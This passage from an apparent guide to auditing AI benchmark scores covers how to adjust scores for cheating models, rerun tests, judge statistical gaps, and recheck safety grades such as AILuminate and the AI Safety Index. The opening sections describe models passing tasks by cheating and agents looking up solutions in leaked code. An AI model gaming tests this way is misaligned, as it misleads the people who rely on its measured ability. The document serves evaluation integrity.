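A checker who finds invalid passes should publish the original score, the adjusted score and the counting rule together, because the adjusted score depends on the rule. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks, 12 of them by cheating, and also tries to cheat on 20 of the tasks it fails. Its original score is 60%. Counting the 12 invalid passes as failures lowers the score to 54%, while excluding all 32 tasks on which the model cheated or tried to cheat raises it to about 64%.

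| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 120/200 | 60.0% |
| Successful cheating counts as failure | 108/200 | 54.0% |
| Successful cheating left out | 108/188 | 57.4% |
| All attempts to cheat left out | 108/168 | 64.3% |

The last rule gives the model a higher score than it had before anyone looked for cheating, because it removes more failures than passes. The label "adjusted for cheating" therefore doesn't adequately explain a score. CAISI suggests discarding the affected samples if cheating is rare, and automatically marking them as failures if it is common.

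A useful report might read: "The model scored 60.0% as published and 54.0% with 12 confirmed cases of cheating counted as failures. Two people read the transcripts of all 120 passes." If the checker read only a sample, the adjusted score is an estimate and needs a range. If a scanner chose the transcripts, the report should give the scanner's model and cut-off. The checker should also review every model in a comparison in the same way, because otherwise the model checked most closely will lose the most points.

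When a task's tests are faulty, it is better to remove the task for all models than to count every failure as a pass, which would also reward wrong solutions. Removing tasks can still favour one model, depending on which tasks the auditors checked. OpenAI looked for flaws only among the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had trouble with, so removing only the 82 flawed problems it found would tend to favour o3.

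## Rerunning the test and deciding whether a difference is real

When a tester has lost the run records or won't release them, a checker can still rerun the test on the model. The rerun shows whether someone else who follows the published description gets about the same score, but it can't show what happened in the original run. If the scores differ, the checker must work out whether the cause is chance, a change in the settings or a mistake by one of the testers.

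### Which settings to fix

The checker starts from the specification of the original test and keeps every setting at its published value. Where a setting is marked "not stated", the checker has to guess its value and should write down the guess, because it may explain a mismatch.

Several groups have measured how much a single setting can change a score. Epoch AI ran open models through different providers, the companies that serve a model to users. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives approximate values from Epoch's chart. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark of geographic and environmental tasks, compared two versions of its prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open models at several settings. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) tested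 coding agents with and without time and memory limits.

| Setting | Comparison | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, worst and best providers | Below 40%, about 80% | The Decoder |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points apart | Epoch AI |
| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 on geographic tasks | 25.8%, 48.4% | *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* |
| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified, low and high | 37.4%, 60.7% | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
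| Tools | gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest), without and with | 72.1%, 90.4% | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* |
| Time and memory limits | Various models on Terminal-Bench-2 (command-line tasks) | Roughly 5 to 10 points apart | Gupta and colleagues |

Much of the provider effect came from providers rejecting requests because of rate limits or returning empty or truncated answers, rather than from how well the model reasoned. Epoch retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. It used this rule only to compare providers, and normally clears such errors before it publishes a score. Providers also handled the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models, so early independent scores for a new open model deserve extra caution.

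The developer's own service is usually the best reference, if the checker can use it. The programming interface can also affect the score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on the customer-service test tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers offer.

The token limit can affect scores even on short multiple-choice tests. Epoch found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly, and some providers allow fewer. The checker also needs the same version of the grader and, if the grader is a language model, the same prompt.

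The prompt can also change which model wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30.1% with GeoNatureAgent's default prompt and beat Haiku by 4.3 points, but Haiku beat Gemini by 6.5 points with the other prompt. These were single runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, though a checker who used the wrong prompt would probably have named the wrong winner.

### Carrying out the rerun

1. Reproduce a known result. Epoch recommends this when using an unfamiliar provider. The checker picks a model whose score several testers agree on and runs it with the same provider and harness. If the score comes out wrong, the setup needs fixing before it can say anything about the disputed result.
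2. Try about 20 questions and read every transcript, looking for truncated answers, broken tools and correct answers that the grader failed to recognise.
3. Decide how many full runs to do, and do all of them. According to Epoch, testers usually average 8 to 32 runs of a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond.
4. Count errors separately from wrong answers, and apply the original tester's rule for including them in the score.
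5. Publish the logs and settings of every run, including any that failed.

Checkers should fix the number of runs in advance because they may be tempted to stop as soon as their score matches the published one. They are also likely to look harder for bugs after a mismatch than after a match, which makes published scores seem more reproducible than they are. Reading the same number of transcripts in both cases reduces this bias.

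### How much of a difference chance can explain

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its authors could have asked. The standard error shows roughly how much a score would vary with a different sample of the same size:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

Suppose a developer publishes 166 correct answers out of 198, or 83.8%, and a checker reruns the test and gets 158, or 79.8%. The standard errors are 2.6 and 2.9 points. If the two runs had used different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.6² + 2.9²), or 3.9 points.

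But both runs used the same questions, so neither had an easier test. With the item-level results, the checker can compare the runs question by question:

| | Right on rerun | Wrong on rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Right as published | 146 | 20 |
| Wrong as published | 12 | 20 |

Only the 32 questions whose marks changed contribute to the gap. The model lost 20 and gained 12, which gives a paired standard error of:

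√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / questions) / questions = √(32 − 8²/198) / 198 = 2.8 points

The gap of 4.0 points is about 1.4 standard errors. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from −1.5 to 9.6 points and includes zero, so chance can explain the gap. Treating each changed question as a coin toss leads to the same conclusion, because a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 would happen about 22% of the time.

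The totals alone don't show whether the difference is real. If the model had lost only 10 questions and gained 2, the scores would still be 166 and 158, but the standard error would fall to 1.7 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the scores match, either. In the example, the true loss could be as high as 9 points. GeoNatureAgent's developers reran Gemini and got 41.9%. Because this fell within the earlier 95% interval of 39.8% to 56.3%, they concluded that their harness reproduces its results. But a rerun could have scored 8 points below the original average of 48.0% and still passed this check.

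If the developer hasn't released item-level results, the checker can use the variation between repeated runs. Suppose five reruns get 158, 163, 160, 166 and 161 questions right. Their average is 161.6 and their standard deviation is about 3.0, so a single further run would typically differ from the average by about 3.3 questions. The published score of 166 is 4.4 above the average. With only five reruns, the difference would have to be more than 9 questions (about 2.8 times the typical difference) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This assumes that the developer published an ordinary run. If it published the best of several, its score will tend to be higher even when both testers did everything right.

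A fixed threshold, such as the 5% of the scale used in the Evaluation Cards audit, is simpler but does not adjust for the number of questions. The next table shows the gap needed to rule out chance at the 95% level if about 16% of marks change between runs, as in the example.

| Questions | Paired standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
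| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

Under this assumption, a 5-point threshold is about right for a test with 250 questions. It flags differences due to chance on a 50-question test and misses real differences on a 10,000-question test.

### Do developers' GPQA-Diamond scores hold up?

Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models, the best-performing one it had tested from each of eight developers. For each model, it subtracted its own score from the published one and divided the difference by its own standard error.

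| Model | Published | Epoch | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

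No difference exceeds one standard error, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark. But the test could only flag scores that were at least about 4 to 6 points too high, depending on the model. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive but would require the developers' item-level results.

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from another tester that the company had endorsed. The other seven scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1 point, assuming the models are independent. The developers may therefore have had a small advantage or none. GPQA-Diamond is easy to reproduce because it needs no tools, so the result is weak evidence about agent benchmarks.

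### Three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks

The HELM rerun covered Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. Batzner and colleagues had item-level results from both the original run and the rerun, so they could trace most of the large mismatches to a cause. They matched questions by a hash of the prompt and the correct answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The other three all involved Entity-Matching, the test with the reordered rows, in which a model judges whether two product listings describe the same item. Both runs had the same 1,000 ID numbers but no questions in common. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by running the recipe with an older and a newer version of the data-processing library pandas. If they had matched questions by ID number, they would have compared answers to different questions.

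Pythia's official score of zero on the reasoning test didn't measure its reasoning, because a formatting rule had left its answers empty. HELM's settings made the software cut off each answer at the first line break, and Pythia's answers in the official run began with one, so the software deleted everything the model had written. The official run used the provider Together AI, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on a local machine.

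The 92% agreement on WikiFact is less impressive than it sounds. The recipe used a temperature of 1, so the answers varied at random. If a model has a probability p of getting a question right, then:

chance that two runs agree = p² + (1 − p)²

If a model has a 4% chance of answering each question correctly, two runs will give the same result, right or wrong, on an average of 92% of questions, because the model usually fails both times. With a 50% chance on each question, the average falls to 50%. A high rate of agreement can therefore mean only that the model is bad at the test. The official WikiFact records also contain one answer per question, while the rerun has five, so the two runs may have followed slightly different procedures.

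Some smaller differences remained on questions that did match, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues suspect that the software that served the model caused them, but they couldn't separate its effect from other possible causes.

### Why LLaMA-65B had two MMLU scores

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face ran three versions of the MMLU code on the same models to find out why.

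| Code | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6 | 55.8 |
| HELM | The letter the model writes | 63.7 | 57.1 |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 version | The most probable option, judged by its letter and full text | 48.8 | 52.7 |

EleutherAI's prompt also left out the line naming the subject. With about 14,000 questions in MMLU, chance can't explain a 15-point gap.

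Correcting every model's score by 15 points wouldn't have solved the problem, because the choice of code affected models differently. Under EleutherAI's code, Falcon-40B lost much less than LLaMA-65B and overtook it, while some weak models scored higher, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, which rose from 25.6 to 33.3. A volunteer then helped update the harness to match the original code. Both scores had been calculated correctly, but scores were comparable only if they came from the same code.

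In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) reran MMLU on 25 models with prompts as uniform as possible. Eighteen of their scores were within 2 points of the published ones, and the largest gap was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1. In their table, the eight models available only through a company's service scored on average 3.1 points lower than their developers had reported, while the 17 models with downloadable weights scored on average 0.5 points higher.

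Mai and Liang list possible reasons for that pattern other than exaggeration by the companies with closed models. The developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had tested internal versions that outsiders couldn't use, and many papers didn't give the full prompts. The Claude models also needed changes to the standard prompt. Claude 3 kept answering in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to tell it to reply with a single letter.

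### Reproducing agent scores

Agent benchmarks are harder to rerun because developers often don't disclose their harness. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools but didn't say which tools it used. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) tries to reconstruct the missing parts.

Mavrin gave the model hundreds of prompts with no tools defined and recorded which ones it tried to call anyway, on the theory that it would reach for tools it knew from training. The model mentioned more than 170 tool names in one category but actually called only a handful. Mavrin supplied those, and built a harness that used Harmony, the message format OpenAI had trained the model on. The scores then came very close to OpenAI's:

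| Benchmark and reasoning effort | OpenAI | Mavrin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

These results show that the published scores are achievable, but not that OpenAI used the same tools. At high effort, Mavrin also restarted runs that had exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) until they produced a final answer. If OpenAI counted such runs as failures, the two scores are based on different rules and may agree partly by coincidence.

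The evidence that an unsuitable harness hurts these models is stronger. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% in OpenAI's tests but 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. In the logs of the leaderboard run, Mavrin found 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the harness didn't offer. *ReCUBE* (2026), a separate coding benchmark, recorded about 25 formatting errors per task when gpt-oss-20b ran in a generic harness.

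Gupta and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division carried out a much larger comparison. They ran each model five times on each benchmark in their own harness, with some adjustments for each model family, and counted every crash as a failure. They then checked whether the published score fell within their 95% interval. They report that 61 of 66 scores were "reproduced or exceeded". But a checker also needs to know which scores came out too high, so reproduced and exceeded scores belong in separate columns.

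| Benchmark | Published scores | Within the interval | Rerun higher | Rerun lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 17 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench-2 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Deep-SWE | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Models added later | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 66 | 44 | 17 | 5 |

By this stricter count, the rerun matched two thirds of the published scores. Some of the 22 mismatches may still be due to chance, since the intervals cover only the uncertainty in Gupta and colleagues' own runs. Others probably arose because the harness differed from the ones the developers used.

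SWE-bench Pro did worst, with two matches out of 11. Gupta and colleagues found that its public test environments contain later versions of the code, where an agent can look up the solution. Doing so raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. If the developers' agents looked up solutions more often than the agents in the rerun, that could explain the four published scores that the rerun didn't reach. Confirming this would require the developers' transcripts.

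### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, tested it and got around 10%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, since its standard error would be about 5 points even if each test had used only 100 problems. But the tests may have differed in several ways. According to a news report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark and thought OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted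 by Candid.Technology, said the company had optimised the released version to make it cheaper and more useful.

A similar dispute had already arisen over the smaller o3-mini. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported over 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% in its own harness. Epoch gave much the same explanations and added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

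OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark made people more suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and that Epoch should have communicated this more clearly. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had access to many problems and solutions before it announced o3, though it had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch kept a separate set private for independent tests. OpenAI's involvement doesn't show that it broke the agreement, but it gave outsiders a good reason to want an independent score.

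Epoch's 10% measures what the released o3 could do in Epoch's harness. It neither confirms nor refutes the 25%, because OpenAI obtained that score with a version of the model that Epoch didn't test. Rerunning the test on today's FrontierMath would add another difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update in June 2026 that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, affecting 42% of the original set. The page also gives the full prompt, the limit of one million tokens per problem and the versions of the Python libraries, so anyone repeating one of Epoch's current tests has much less to guess.

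### Deciding what to report

Before the rerun, the checker should decide how large a difference would matter. If a model needs 80% for a certain grade, a 2-point drop matters from 81% but not from 95%. If the rerun gives a different score, the logs are worth sending to the original tester before publishing, because the tester may recognise a wrong setting immediately. An unexplained difference isn't evidence of dishonesty.

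| Result | When it applies | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | The scores are close, and the interval rules out a difference large enough to matter | Both scores, the interval and any settings that differed | Llama 3 70B on MMLU: 79.5 published, 79.3 on rerun |
| Differs within error | Chance can explain the gap, but the interval includes differences that would matter | The gap and its interval, and how many more runs or questions would help | The 166 and 158 correct answers out of 198 |
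| Differs with a known cause | Chance can't explain the gap, and changing one setting or rule removes most of it | Both scores, the cause, and which score suits which purpose | LLaMA-65B on MMLU |
| Differs unexplained | Chance can't explain the gap, and the checker has tried the likely causes | The gap, the causes tried and the original tester's reply | The remaining changes in Pythia's answers on HELM |
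| Cannot be tested | The model version, the questions or an essential setting is unavailable | What is missing and who could supply it | The version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 |

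## Checking a safety grade given to a company or a model

To check a safety grade, the checker first traces the evidence behind it, as with any score, and then finds out how that evidence was converted into a letter or level. An AILuminate grade follows a formula, so anyone with the right counts can recalculate it. A checker can also recalculate the averages of the reviewers' grades in the AI Safety Index, but not the judgements behind those grades.

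### AILuminate: a grade by formula

In June 2026 the AILuminate safety test was at version 1.0. According to MLCommons, it has 12,000 private prompts per language for official tests and another 12,000 public ones for practice. The prompts cover twelve hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A set of evaluation models marks which of the tested system's answers violate the standard. MLCommons then compares the number of violations with that of a reference model, which it builds from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

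The results table gives grades but no violation rates, so this worked example uses an invented reference model that violates the standard in 2% of its answers, or 240 out of 12,000.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | 0 to 11 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
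| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |

A chat system with 96 violations has 0.4 times as many as the reference model, so it is graded Very Good. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference model with 120 violations, the same system would have 0.8 times as many and its grade would fall to Good. Excellent has a fixed threshold, but the thresholds for the other grades depend on the reference model.

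Chance can change a grade near a boundary. A system with 110 violations also gets Very Good, but the standard error of that count is about 10, so another set of prompts could easily produce 120 or more. Mistakes by the evaluation models matter less if they affect both systems equally. If the evaluators wrongly flagged 12 extra answers from each, the counts would be 122 and 252, and the grade would still be Very Good.

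The published grades also show that the description of the reference model is incomplete. MLCommons gave Very Good to Gemma 2 9b, which is small enough to be part of the reference, and Good to Llama 3.1 8b, another small open-weight model. A simple average of Gemma and the next-best small model doesn't fit these grades. For Gemma to have less than half the reference's violations, the other model would need more than three times as many as Gemma. That would put the other model at more than 1.5 times the reference, which is Fair, but Llama got Good. MLCommons must therefore have combined the two models in some other way, or used a reference that didn't include Gemma. Taking the worse of the two rates, for example, would fit the grades. To recalculate a real grade, a checker has to ask for the method as well as the counts.

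It also helps to check which system received the grade, since Mistral Large got Fair through its ordinary interface and Good with output moderation. The 15 systems in the English results are all from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their grades don't show how safe the same companies' current products are. MLCommons says a Good grade means that a system presents no more risk than the reference within the hazards tested, not that it is free of risk. The test uses single artificial prompts, so it can't show how a system behaves over a long conversation.

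MLCommons requires anyone quoting its official results to state the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the system tested and the date of retrieval. A grade without these details is hard to trace. A claim that a named model has an AILuminate jailbreak grade deserves particular suspicion, because the jailbreak test is a version 0.5 draft and MLCommons removed the models' names from its report.

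### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and arranged it in grading sheets. Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they were asked to judge. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

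The reviewers worked from descriptions of each grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. One reviewer might base a Current Harms grade mainly on benchmark scores and another mainly on lawsuits, and the final letter wouldn't show the difference.

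Each domain has a fixed weight of one sixth of the overall grade. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as each Information Sharing indicator.

### Recalculating the overall scores

The Institute publishes an overall score to two decimals but gives only letters for the domains. Anthropic's letters, with their values on the Institute's scale, are C+ (2.3) for Risk Assessment, B- (2.7) for Current Harms, B- (2.7) for Safety Frameworks, D+ (1.3) for Existential Safety, B (3.0) for Governance and Accountability, and B+ (3.3) for Information Sharing. These values average 2.55, but the published overall score is 2.66.

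The difference makes sense if each letter covers every score from its own value up to the next letter's. A C+ would then mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's lowest possible score is 2.55, and the highest is just under the average of the next six values:

(2.7 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 1.7 + 3.3 + 3.7) / 6 = 2.90

The same calculation works for all nine companies.

| Company | Lowest possible | Published score | Upper limit | Published grade |
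|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 2.90 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 2.45 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.27 | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.47 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.07 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.12 | D- |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.95 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.80 | F |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.75 | F |

The overall letters follow the same rule. If the Institute rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-, and six of the nine companies would have a higher grade than they do. The domain letters can't be rounded to the nearest either, because Meta's total could then be at most 1.26 and Z.ai's at most 0.82, both below the published totals. Averaging the printed letters therefore gives scores that are too low. Meta would come out at 1.05, a D instead of a D+.

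The rule also settles a contradiction in the report, which gives OpenAI a C in the table and a C+ in the text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so C is correct. The Future of Life Institute's web page describes a scale of whole letters only, but the numbers fit the scale in the full report, which includes plus and minus grades.

A checker can't go much further, because the Institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential and doesn't publish the numerical domain scores. For instance, the report states that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment. That may well be true, but readers can't confirm it, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain.

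Readers also can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, which matters when scores are close. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a grade by one step of 0.3, the company's overall score would rise by 0.0125. The order of these two companies could therefore depend on one reviewer's grade in one domain. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C since the previous edition is almost as fragile, since it missed the higher grade by 0.02. The Institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer after that edition, so a small change in a score may not reflect a change at the company. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large for these factors to change their order.

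### Following one benchmark into the grading sheets

The grading sheet for Current Harms has nine indicators, four of which are sets of benchmark results. One of these four is HELM Safety, a group of five tests from Stanford University. HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam measure resistance to attempts to provoke harmful answers, and SimpleSafetyTests checks responses to clearly dangerous requests. BBQ measures social bias, and XSTest tests whether a model is harmless without being unhelpful. The Institute retrieved the results on May 31, 2026. The last column below is a plain average of the five scores.

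| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Published average | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
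| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Rounding explains the difference for DeepSeek but not for Gemini. Gemini's published 0.87 matches its average on the four tests other than BBQ, so somebody may have left out its zero on BBQ. That could be reasonable, because BBQ counts only exact matches, and a score of exactly zero looks more like answers in a format the software didn't recognise than like extreme bias. But Mistral's average still includes a suspiciously low 0.14, and would rise from 0.67 to about 0.81 without it.

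Gemini's average is also wrong in the next table, for AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that regulations or company policies would prohibit. Its published average is 0.77, but an average can't be lower than all four category scores, which are 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85. In both tables, Gemini's average matches that of Grok 4.3, the next model with results, so a copying mistake could explain both errors. A reader could check the averages against Stanford's own leaderboard.

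It is impossible to tell whether these errors changed Google DeepMind's grade, because the reviewers also had the individual test scores and may have ignored the averages. Benchmarks were also only part of the Current Harms domain. Grok has the same published HELM Safety average as Gemini, but xAI got an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind got a C, because reviewers also considered reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. Still, Google DeepMind's overall score of 2.01 is so close to the boundary that lowering its Current Harms score by 0.1 would reduce its overall grade from a C to a C-.

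A third set of results, from the Center for AI Safety, appears to mislabel its score for dangerous virology questions. The sheet defines the score as the rate at which a model refuses these questions, so DeepSeek's 100 would be a perfect result. But the score goes into an average in which lower is better, which only makes sense if the score is the share of questions the model did not refuse. Alibaba's average in the same table covers only five of the six tests, because Alibaba has no result for attacks on agents.

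### Which models did the benchmarks test?

The Institute set out to judge each company's current flagship. The HELM sheets list Opus 4.7 for Anthropic and GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's flagship on June 3 only if models with restricted access don't count. Anthropic had published an assessment of another model, Mythos Preview, in April, and the Institute's introduction describes that model's hacking abilities as unprecedented. For the other companies, a checker would have to compare the list with their release notes. Meta's model, Muse Spark, had no results on any of the four benchmark indicators, so its D- for Current Harms must come from the other five.

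By the time the Index appeared in July, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model is in the benchmark tables. The Institute states its cut-off date, so the omission isn't a mistake, but a reader in July could easily assume that the grades covered the new models.

The sheets also don't always describe the same version of a company's model. The benchmark tables list Grok 4.3, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, while the sheets on fine-tuning, watermarking and privacy list Grok 4.2, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 Max. The Risk Assessment sheet links to a model card for Grok 4.1. A company's grade can combine evidence about several versions, so it would be wrong to treat it as a grade for any one of them.

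The links need checking too. The fine-tuning sheet lists DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 as models whose weights anyone can download, but its links lead to DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and a Google search. The sheet may be right about all three models, but the links don't show that it is.

Another entry seems to be in the wrong row. Under Alibaba Cloud, the sheet on safety incidents quotes a survey answer about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. According to the methodology section, Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the survey. Z.ai did, and the report elsewhere praises Z.ai for its incident-response infrastructure, so the answer may belong to Z.ai. The survey responses in the report's second appendix should show which company gave it. A misplaced answer could matter because the two companies' scores differ by only 0.01.

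### What the Institute can't verify

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that simply discloses little, so an F can mean that reviewers saw bad evidence or that they saw almost none. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

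Some entries record a legal duty instead of a company's behaviour. For watermarking, the sheet gives "Yes" to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because a Chinese national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. It mentions that the government has acted against companies that don't comply, but reports no test of whether these three companies' products carry the labels. Google DeepMind's "Yes", by contrast, refers to a specific system, SynthID.

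Nearly everything the Institute relied on is open to inspection. It preferred companies' own documents to second-hand reports wherever possible, used the same search procedure for each company and marked survey answers as such. Its 35-question survey gave companies a chance to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine responded. The Institute publishes the grading sheets in full and invites corrections. These practices are a good defence against the charge that the grades are arbitrary, and they let readers find errors like the one in Gemini's average. However, only someone with confidential access could detect a false statement in a company's own report.

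The choice of indicators also reflects the Institute's views. Two of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain are whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could be open about its products and still do badly on both, which is a reason to read the indicators before describing the domain's grade as a measure of transparency.

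### How often do raters agree?

The Institute doesn't publish a figure for how closely its reviewers agreed, but another study of AI companies does. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined promises that 16 companies had made to the US government. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. Two researchers independently made all 480 decisions, then discussed their disagreements with the rest of the team.

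They initially agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. Chance explains part of this agreement, as it did on WikiFact. The average company met about 53% of the indicators, and two people who each said yes at random that often would agree about half the time. The 75.6% is therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to vague commitments, such as a promise to protect children, and to differences in how much detail companies published.

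The disagreements are common enough to affect close rankings. There were 117, or about seven per company, and OpenAI led Anthropic for first place by only one indicator. Discussion settled each one, but another team might have settled some differently. The Institute's reviewers probably did not agree more often, since they had the harder task of choosing among 13 letter grades and deciding for themselves how much each piece of evidence should count. The Institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which.

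Wang and colleagues released all 480 final scores with a justification for each, so readers can resolve inconsistencies in the paper. For example, the abstract gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The paper also reports that 11 companies scored zero on this commitment and that the best ones met two of its three indicators. Even if all five remaining companies had met two, the average would be only 10 out of 48, or 20.8%, so the 22.9% must be wrong if the other statements are right. A reader who found a similar contradiction in one of the Index's domain scores would have to ask the Institute.

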